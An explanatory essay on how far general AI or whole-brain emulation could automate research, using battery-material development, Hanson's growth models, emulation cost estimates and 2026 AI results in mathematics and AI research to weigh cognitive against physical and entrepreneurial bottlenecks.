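# Automating research with general AI or brain emulation, and the limits of automation in physical and entrepreneurial work

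## Which parts of research and innovation could a machine do?

Research and innovation cover all the work from a first question about nature to the sale of a product that depends on the answer. Much of it is thinking: reading earlier studies, forming theories, designing experiments and interpreting results. Two technologies could in principle do this thinking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. Whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. The rest of the work takes place in laboratories, factories, banks and government offices, and the ability to think well does not by itself give a machine access to them.

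*What if we could automate invention?*, an essay in the economics of innovation newsletter New Things Under the Sun, argues that general AI or brain emulation would automate many of the remaining cognitive tasks "in a stroke", but that invention would be only partly automated as long as people did the physical work and the entrepreneurial work of turning discoveries into something society values. Cognitive tasks consist of thinking with information, physical tasks of working on matter, and entrepreneurial tasks of choosing what to build, raising money, bearing risk and winning customers. A chemist may do all three by planning a synthesis, carrying it out, and then asking a funder to pay for the next one.

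### A battery material, from question to product

A battery with a pure lithium negative electrode can store far more energy than one with the graphite electrode used in today's phones, but it wears out quickly. The electrolyte, the liquid between the electrodes, breaks down where it touches them. A chemist might ask which additive, mixed in at a few per cent, would prevent this breakdown.

In *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of the cognitive work of searching for additives. The models extracted 822 fluorine-containing molecules from published studies, and another model proposed related molecules until the library held 24,327. Quantum-mechanical calculations supplied electronic properties, and five language models ranked the 21,131 molecules with complete data.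 Five graduate students with battery experience then rated the top candidates without knowing which model had nominated each one.

People did the physical work. They bought nine additives, dried and purified them, mixed them into electrolyte inside an argon-filled glovebox and sealed the mixtures into coin cells. One of the four tests took 100 hours per run because it held a cell at ten successive voltages for ten hours each. Cells containing the two best additives kept at least 78.9% of their capacity after 80 charging cycles, against 11.3% for cells without an additive. The team tested three of the nine additives first and gave the results to the models before the next ranking. Cells kept at least 60% of their capacity with one of the first three additives and with five of the next six. With only nine molecules tested, luck may explain some of the improvement, but the second ranking used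 information that could only come from lab experiments. The team stopped after two rounds because of time and cost.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, found a wider gap between calculation and experiment. They used about a thousand cloud computers to screen 32.6 million candidate materials for solid electrolytes in under 80 hours. Then they ground powders with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into pellets, sealed the pellets in quartz and baked them for five hours. Attempts to make three of the four compounds they had chosen all produced the same known material. The fourth compound had the predicted structure, but not the conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre they had simulated near room temperature. Its measured conductivity was about a fiftieth of that even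 at 100 °C, where ions move more easily.

Machines can run some physical experiments without human hands. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent to an automated laboratory that grows and measures thin films. The agent planned and ran 18 experiments on lithium cobalt oxide, a standard battery material. Its first choice of temperature, 600 °C, failed, and it later got the best films at 670 °C. However, the agent had only one setting to vary, and chemists already understand the material well.

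A battery material that works in a coin cell is still far from being usable in a car. Discovery is one part of making a new battery, and "some would argue, a small part", as Srinivasan (2020), director of an energy-storage centre at a US government laboratory, put it. In *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain that besides having high conductivity, a solid electrolyte must block electrons, stay chemically stable, withstand mechanical stress and suit a manufacturing process. Researchers typically invent materials in grams. According to Argonne National Laboratory, making kilograms can require substantial changes to the process, and the cost and quality are uncertain until someone has made them. Goodwin (2026), chief technologist at the British technology centre CPI, calls the move from grams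 to pilot batches a critical bottleneck.

*The A-Sample* (2022), by the battery maker SES AI, divides the path to an electric car into six stages. Each stage involves a different mix of the three kinds of work.

| Stage | What has to happen | Main kinds of work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | The idea works in coin cells or very small pouch cells | Cognitive, physical | 5 years or more |
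| Pre-A sample | Small multilayer cells pass industry tests; a carmaker joins on a small scale | Physical, cognitive | 1–3 years |
| A-sample | Full-size cells meet the specification; joint spending reaches $50–100 million | All three | 1–2 years |
| B-sample | Cells work in modules and packs; suppliers and production methods take shape | Physical, entrepreneurial | 1–2 years |
| C/D-sample | Cells from a real production line run in hundreds or thousands of test vehicles | Physical | 1–2 years |
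| Start of production | The firm meets its customer's volume, cost and liability terms | Entrepreneurial, physical | Open-ended |

The durations add up to at least nine years. SES AI has its own product to take through these stages, but a government estimate is no shorter. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years for new classes of material, and at 20 years for the lithium-ion battery. Part of the delay is serial time, taken by steps that must follow one another. For example, engineers must design a battery pack before anyone can certify it. Another part comes from how firms organise the work. The Volta Foundation's *Defining Materials Qualification Pathways in the Battery Industry* (2026) recommends that customers start evaluating a material before it is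 fully mature, so that some stages overlap.

Somebody also has to decide which battery to build and find the money. Two American firms are developing solid-state batteries, in which a solid replaces most or all of the liquid electrolyte. QuantumScape's cell needs a new manufacturing process, while Factorial Energy designed one that can be made on much of the industry's existing equipment. Pasternack (2026), in *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades*, reports that QuantumScape has worked for 15 years, run up a deficit of more than $3.9 billion and reached a pilot line. An earlier firm, A123 Systems, began in 2001 with battery chemistry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A company executive described to the National Academies a first customer in power tools, a large stock-market listing in 2009 and about $1 billion of investment in factories. A123 filed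 for bankruptcy in 2012.

### Two candidates for the thinking

The definition of AGI specifies only performance, so such a system might develop from today's language models and need not work like a brain. In the battery example, it could do the reading, ranking and interpretation, as well as the desk work of the later stages, such as planning test schedules or drafting applications to regulators. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power, and concludes that the gap between AI and people would widen as computers improve. Controlling a body is a separate matter, and the paper discusses the possibility that an advanced AI could adapt to robot bodies, even large swarms of them, much as people adapt to vehicles and tools.

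An accurate emulation of a person's brain would have that person's memories, training and temperament. An emulated electrochemist would therefore know electrochemistry from the first day and have the practical judgement that seldom gets into papers. It would also have the electrochemist's blind spots, and might not want to spend a hundred subjective years studying additives.

General AI and brain emulations could work in ways that people cannot. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky points out that AI systems able to do research could make copies of themselves, including temporary ones, and run at different speeds, as digital copies of people could. Neither would need sleep. Adding another copy of a program requires only a computer to run it on, whereas raising and training a research chemist takes about 25 years.

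General AI and brain emulations are not defined as having hands, money or legal standing. A program cannot lift a flask, and under present law it cannot own a furnace or be held liable in court for a battery fire. People could connect it to robots, give it a budget or change the law. Whether and how soon they do so is a separate question from how well the machine thinks.

### Why invention differs from other work

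Economists usually measure technological progress by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a battery factory makes 3% more cells this year with the same staff and equipment, its total factor productivity has risen by 3%. Adding the same kind of equipment brings smaller and smaller gains, so in standard growth theory a lasting rise in income per person depends on new ideas. Unlike a machine, an idea can also be used in every factory at once.

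A robot that packs cells makes packing cheaper, while a machine that invents can improve the cells, the packing robot and the next inventing machine. New Things Under the Sun illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. Suppose that each step up in technology takes twice as much inventors' work as the last, and that the number of human inventors doubles every century. Technology then advances one step per century for as long as the population keeps growing. If machines do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, then after a step that took a century, the next takes 20 years, the one after that four, and the following one less than a year. Progress accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. In this example, it would slow down if each step less than doubled the number of machines.

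Some economists of AI think this emphasis on research is misplaced. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a researcher's job draws on so many abilities that AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs, and that automating those jobs would be worth more. This claim is about economic value, so it could be right even if research sped up enormously. It also suggests that AI capable of replacing researchers could do much of the office work between a discovery and a sale.

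The runaway result in the made-up example happens only if machines do every part of inventing. If they do only some parts, the others can become bottlenecks, tasks that limit the whole result no matter how well people or machines do the rest. New Things Under the Sun compares this to a class project in which each student has a different part and nobody may leave until everyone has finished, so the fastest student gains nothing by working faster.

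How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, inputs combine in fixed proportions, as each coin cell needs one casing. Below one, every input is essential, and the scarce input caps output even when the other is unlimited. Above one, enough of the plentiful input can replace the scarce one. Suppose that machines analyse data and only people run experiments. If much more analysis let chemists make the same discoveries from very few experiments, the lack of robots to run experiments would hardly matter. The solid-electrolyte search offers some support for this possibility, since calculation cut 32.6 million candidates to 23 before any lab work. But lab work on a handful of compounds then exposed errors that the calculation had missed, which is a reason for doubt.

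### All of it, or 99%

Karnofsky uses the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, and narrower than AGI. With PASTA, new ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would have more ideas. He says today's computers do not set off this loop because people still do some of the necessary steps and the human population grows slowly.

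Karnofsky's later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, called full automation the weakest point of his argument. AI might automate only 99% of what scientific and technological advance requires, and the remaining 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance. Even if automation were complete, research might still have to wait for real experiments to finish. Karnofsky had also relied on surveys that asked experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He conceded that the experts may have pictured something slightly weaker, with much smaller effects.

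The share of research tasks a machine can do may differ from the share of time it saves. The computer screening by Chen and colleagues took under 80 hours, about 0.1% of the time to production if that takes nine years. Making the screening instantaneous would bring the battery to market less than four days sooner. This figure understates what better thinking could save, because engineers think at every stage and a wiser choice of material at the start could prevent a failure six years later. The value of automating 99% of tasks therefore depends on how much of the nine years is spent on thinking, or on mistakes that better thinking would avoid, rather than on building, waiting and persuading.

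Karnofsky accepts most of the objection but replies that extreme automation need not reach the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because together these would provide more energy, materials and computing power for the next round of development. This reply has some force. Many of the steps in bringing a new battery to market exist because a carmaker must trust the cell and drivers must buy the car, and a system of machines building machines would have fewer outsiders to satisfy. It would still need durable batteries, though, and tests of how long they last.

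Karnofsky admits that he has not shown how each necessary activity could go quickly enough, but he expects closer study to support his view. New Things Under the Sun predicts instead that the last few per cent of tasks will prove more important and more difficult than expected, and that full automation will always seem close. Both pieces date from the early 2020s, several years before a language model ran 18 experiments on its own in Tokyo.

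## Could copies of human brains do the research?

Whole-brain emulation might automate research before anyone understands how thinking works, since engineers would only have to copy a working brain. The economist Robin Hanson has written about the consequences since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared emulating a brain, which he then called "uploading", to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this without understanding the program.

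### Hanson's economics of copies

Hanson's forecast depends on five premises, all of them open to dispute.

- Human-level AI is harder to achieve than a computer with the power of a brain. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, thought the hardware might well exist long before anyone could write a program that thinks. Progress in AI since then has weakened this premise more than any of the others.
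- Good models of small parts of the brain are enough. If engineers can predict how each cell or synapse responds to its neighbours, the whole model should behave like the original. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to work at the level of molecules, and that this makes the project infeasible. The neuroscientist Randal Koene had a different hunch, which he gave in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He expected to need detailed wiring and many electrical recordings, but probably not a map of every molecule.
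- Human work stays valuable even when computers do much of it. Otherwise the copies could not earn enough to pay for their own hardware. Cheap human-level AI would remove this condition.
- Copying is cheap and legal. Hanson foresaw bans, but thought that without a world government some country would eventually allow it.
- A few capable people agree to many copies at low pay. Hanson needs only a few, because their copies could fill most jobs.

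Hanson explains the effect on wages with an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer to copy herself. The copy would borrow money for its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. She accepts if she thinks such a life is worth living, and she and her copies keep accepting offers until pay falls to the lowest level they will tolerate. Other lawyers then have to compete at that wage. In research, the process might start with a laboratory's best electrochemist. The website for Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes training an emulation for a job and copying it a million times.

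With enough hardware, emulations could also think faster than people. Hanson calculated in 1994 that future nanomechanical computers might run a brain at 260 times human speed inside a robot body 7 millimetres tall. At that speed, a 100-hour battery test would seem to the emulation to last three years. But he noted that early emulations would work alongside ordinary people and manage physical processes that run at a human pace, so very high speeds might not be worth the cost of faster hardware.

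Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, from 2001, extends the argument to the whole economy. Output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them. The machines may be emulations or other AI, and Hanson assumes that a good robot body lets an emulation do physical work too. Steady growth g is

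g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace people, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. Growth jumps to 45%, which doubles output every 18 months. If people keep jobs worth a share of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

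Almost all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If those prices are held constant, the same formula gives growth of just over 4% even after machines have replaced everyone, which is no faster than Hanson's starting point. The model also lets firms produce any amount of capital instantly, so it has no delays for building or testing. On the other hand, it holds the growth of general technology at 1%, so the machines never speed up research.

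Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, a fall in the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger fall leaves no steady growth rate. A model this sensitive is a poor guide to exact doubling times. *The Age of Em* raises the possibility of a doubling every few weeks.

In the main version, wages fall as fast as computer prices and may drop below what a person needs to live on, while people who own enough capital grow richer. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview about the book, Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of his forecast being completely accurate below one in a thousand. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), was willing to grant the technology but did not find Hanson's reasoning from it rigorous.

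### How to make an emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the engineering problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts their distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. The distinction matters for research because scientists have to work on new problems that the records of their past don't cover.

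Neuroscientists first record living neurons with electrodes or fluorescent proteins that glow when a neuron is active. These recordings later help them set the model's parameters. The next steps destroy the brain. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, and marks the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another, to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome.

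People then correct the software's mistakes. Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Schons adds that a tracing program from Google cuts this work by a factor of about 80. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

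Expansion microscopy may be cheaper for large brains. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. Fluorescent antibodies can then reveal which receptor proteins a synapse contains, information that electron microscopes mostly miss.

A connectome alone does not determine what a brain will do. Modellers also need the rules by which neurons respond to signals and by which their connections change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates these rules by timescale. Biophysicists have tested equations for the responses that take milliseconds. They know far less about how synapses strengthen, weaken and disappear over hours and weeks. These slower changes are hard to study because imaging at high enough resolution destroys the tissue,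 so nobody can look at the same synapse twice.

Most current models avoid the problem by keeping the connections fixed. An emulated chemist built this way might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not remember the morning's results. Errors in the rules for slow changes in the brain could be just as serious. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences change how people learn and feel, so a copy with slightly wrong rules might behave like the original person on a strong drug.

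### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm's brain. The best recordings of its neural activity cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, in worms that cannot move. According to the LessWrong essay, the most advanced model of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, which reproduces the worm's basic movements but cannot learn.

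Zebrafish larvae are easier to record than worms in some ways, although they have far more neurons. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it behaved, then scanned the same brain. Such data are rare, and they are valuable because they show how wiring relates to activity in a single animal.

Fruit flies have received the most attention. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes his plan to make the method available across biology. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the connectome to build a model of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. The researchers silenced most of the model so that it would not interfere, then activated its taste neurons for sugar. The signals spread to the neurons that control feeding,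 much as in real flies.

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, said it had uploaded a fly. A video showed a virtual fly walk to food, stop to groom itself and then eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team had joined the Berkeley brain model to published models of the fly's visual system and body. A handful of neurons sent simple commands such as "turn" or "groom" to separate programs that moved the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected each movement. Vision had little influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones.

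Two weeks later a team at the University of Washington attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that even a small network contains enough structure for machine learning to turn its activity into realistic leg movements. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the animal. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that his fly was not a full copy. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes the harder test of whether the model shows known signs of working memory, such as the activity pattern that tracks which way a fly is facing.

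Eon's model also had no nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* now covers both the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which together have more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware. Future models could use it to replace some of the connections Eon chose by hand.

No complete connectome, or map of neural connections, exists for the mouse. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of one by 2028. Simulating many neurons is much easier than obtaining data on how they connect. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

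### What one human emulation would take

The LessWrong essay also estimates the cost of making and running a human emulation. Its author used Anthropic's AI model Claude for calculations and writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the detail behind the estimates. The arithmetic is mostly correct, but several of the inputs are guesses.

Imaging a whole human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes, costing around $4 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 people, or robots doing equivalent work, to prepare the tissue. This estimate assumes that two existing techniques can be combined, which nobody has yet done. One can resolve synapses but is slow, and the other is 56 times faster but too coarse to resolve them.

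Running the copy would take between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Most neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives can skip more than 99.9% of the updates. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold the state of 170 trillion synapses at all times. The central estimate of 20,000 chips also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown for detailed brain models. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

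The speed limit of about five times human speed has a different cause. The program advances the whole brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds, and updating the neurons takes about 11 of them. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, which is too short for that update. Using more chips per copy could raise the limit at greater cost, but near 100 times human speed, the delay in sending signals between chips would take up all the time available for each step.

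Some of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Quantity | Estimate | Under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 16,000 microscope-years | 900,000 with the optics that resolve synapses today; 190,000 with electron microscopes |
| Learning how neurons change | $100 million for a million measurements | $5–10 billion for 100 million measurements; nobody knows how many are necessary |
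| Chips per copy | 20,000 | 400,000 to 1,000,000 if the program updates every synapse at every step |
| Cost of an hour | $40,000 | About $40 if a compact AI model could imitate the copy with a thousandth of the computing |

The last row matters most for Hanson's argument. At $40,000 an hour and up to five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's work costs between $8,000 and $40,000. The essay's figure for an experienced human professional is $200. If prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in 2001, emulations would become as cheap as human professionals in 11 to 15 years. A million copies would also need 20 billion chips, 500 times the essay's forecast for the world's total at the end of 2026. At $40 an hour, copying researchers would be profitable immediately. But a compact model trained to imitate an emulation would be a simulation in the 2008 sense, and according to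 the essay, it probably would not stay faithful to the person over months or years.

Making the first emulation would also take months, even if a superintelligent AI did all the design and analysis. The essay allows 3 to 12 months for finding the neuron rules, because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Scanning a mouse and testing its emulation would take another two to four months, and the human scan two to four more. The team could not skip the mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back for an important molecule they had missed. The total is about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

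Even this schedule depends on factories building about 64,000 microscopes, the number needed for a three-month human scan, while the earlier experiments are under way. Checking whether a copy stays sane and keeps its skills would add more time, because a copy running at five times human speed would take at least ten weeks to live through one year.

AI might shorten some stages, for example by replacing many experiments on neurons with molecular simulations. These simulations currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as the experiments, but they have more room to improve. The essay expresses doubt that a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, though it acknowledges that this view doesn't rest on a thorough search for one. Copied researchers also could not help with the experiments needed to create the first copy.

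### Emulation or AGI first?

Hanson expected emulations first mainly because of what AI researchers told him about their own fields. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said that researchers with at least 20 years' experience typically thought their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in that time, and that progress wasn't speeding up. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries. Language models have since improved far faster, so the projection no longer gives much reason to expect emulations first.

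Researchers disagreed about the two routes even before the recent progress in AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% included brain emulation in their choices, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did.

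Forecasts for emulation itself have changed less. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combined uncertain trends in scanning, computing, funding and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is feasible. Schons estimates that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, will take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

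Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, since the data will come from many brains. It would lack the memories and training of any particular person. Hanson's plan to copy the best researcher in a field would have to wait until a specific person can be emulated, and nobody has estimated well how difficult that would be.

AI could shorten Schons' timetable by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but he doubts that these gains would multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another and on tissue chemistry. Much more funding would also help, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. According to the LessWrong essay, AGI will probably come first, and emulations could follow within a few years.

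Emulation could still come before AGI if AI stopped improving. Koene (2024) argues in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* that the growth in computing behind recent AI cannot continue for long, because computing clusters will become too expensive. If that growth ends before AGI arrives, further progress may depend on knowledge of how different parts of the brain work together, which emulation research would provide. This argument supports some funding for emulation as insurance, but it does not show that a human emulation would be ready soon. Research on brains might lead to better AI long before it led to a copied person.

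### What carries over to AGI

Hanson meant his growth model to cover both brain emulation and AI, and in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) he announced the model's first version as an analysis of "uploads or AIs". Since firms could copy either kind of machine, competition would push pay for the same work towards the cost of running a copy, and income would shift from workers to the owners of capital. These conclusions apply more strongly to AI, because it needs far less hardware. According to the LessWrong essay, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

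Hanson expected emulations copied from one mind to be at a disadvantage in creative work, because they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A laboratory with 10,000 copies of one electrochemist might therefore discover less than a laboratory with 100 different electrochemists. The same limit applies to AI.

Other conclusions depend on the copies being people. Hanson's lawyer stops making copies when she thinks their lives would no longer be worth living, and her judgement sets a floor under wages. The price of an AI system that someone owns has no such floor unless the law creates one, so it can fall to the cost of chips and electricity. Hanson also expected competition to favour emulated people who valued life even when it was hard or short. In his scenario, billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost all jobs, need new voting rules, and go mad after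 centuries of subjective experience. AI developers choose what to train a system to do and can retrain or replace it, so none of this follows for AGI.

An emulation would inherit a person's skill with physical objects, an advantage in the laboratory that the definition of AGI does not include. Hanson imagined emulated workers controlling robot bodies from a distance. Even so, he expected in 1994 that programmers would face competition from emulations sooner than janitors would.

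## How much research thinking does AI already do?

In November 2026, the best AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they failed at most of the ordinary freelance projects that testers gave them. How much of the thinking AI can take over varies by field and by research step, and depends heavily on how easily someone can check the answer.

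### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians need no laboratory, so nearly all their work is thinking. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can ever break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found a case in which it does. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) puts the time at 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work in total.

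The agents' contribution to the idea is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to turn the method into a complete proof.

A month later OpenAI showed that such results can be cheap. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that an average result used about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about one in eleven. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn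 three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

One of the October papers took far more computing and proved part of the Riemann hypothesis's claim about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In November, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, working with unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is not quite the same as how much depends on it. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. But the results were not just a harvest of easy counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases.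 Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how fast, advanced in the same way. The October release included a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another paper gave a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use that algorithm soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he expects practical uses once people, or other AI systems, understand the new ideas well enough to apply them.

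### Why cheap checking put these fields first

A success rate of one in eleven is useful only because a computer can use Lean to reject faulty proofs with almost no effort, so mathematicians don't have to read all the failures. In the October release, 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof. A person still has to read the formal statement at the top of each proof, because Lean cannot check whether it matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. For the October result on prime numbers, that statement is nine lines long.

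Checking also helps train the models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from letting models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. A chemistry model could learn the same way, but somebody would have to run an experiment for every attempt.

Some AI systems check mathematical proofs without Lean. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Aletheia, which writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and passes it to a second program that looks for mistakes and sends the proof back for revision. In February 2026 mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished research problems, and Aletheia solved six, the best result.

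Easy checking does not guarantee faster progress, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for changes of pace in public records of discovery. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports the sharpest change in software security, where the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR also looked at seven records of algorithmic progress that a computer can score automatically, including the strength of the chess engine Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model. If easy checking were enough, these should have sped up too, but METR saw no clear change.

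METR calls this a puzzle and suggests several explanations. Companies may have spent much more on finding security flaws, the optimisation problems may be harder for language models, or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The records also end in August, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

### Research on AI itself

Research on AI is mostly digital, and its results can often be scored. The companies that do it also have more data on their own work than anyone else. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected some of this data. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Google DeepMind reported figures on its own progress in October, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

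| Measure | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | How much people planned and corrected |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | How important that work was |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, as estimated by METR | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | Progress on tasks without clear answers |
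| Google DeepMind's internal capability index | Steady rise, with no significant speed-up | How fast it would have risen without AI |

These findings are compatible, mainly because a company can hand most of its coding to AI without doing research much faster. Researchers still have to decide what to train and wait for experiments on a limited supply of chips. At DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A large speedup in one part of the work can also have a small effect on the whole. In 2025, DeepMind's program AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used in training the company's Gemini model by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

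The share of work that AI did with little supervision has a similar limit. If AI did 26% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. Output would double only if AI also helped with much of the remaining 74%, or if something else raised it.

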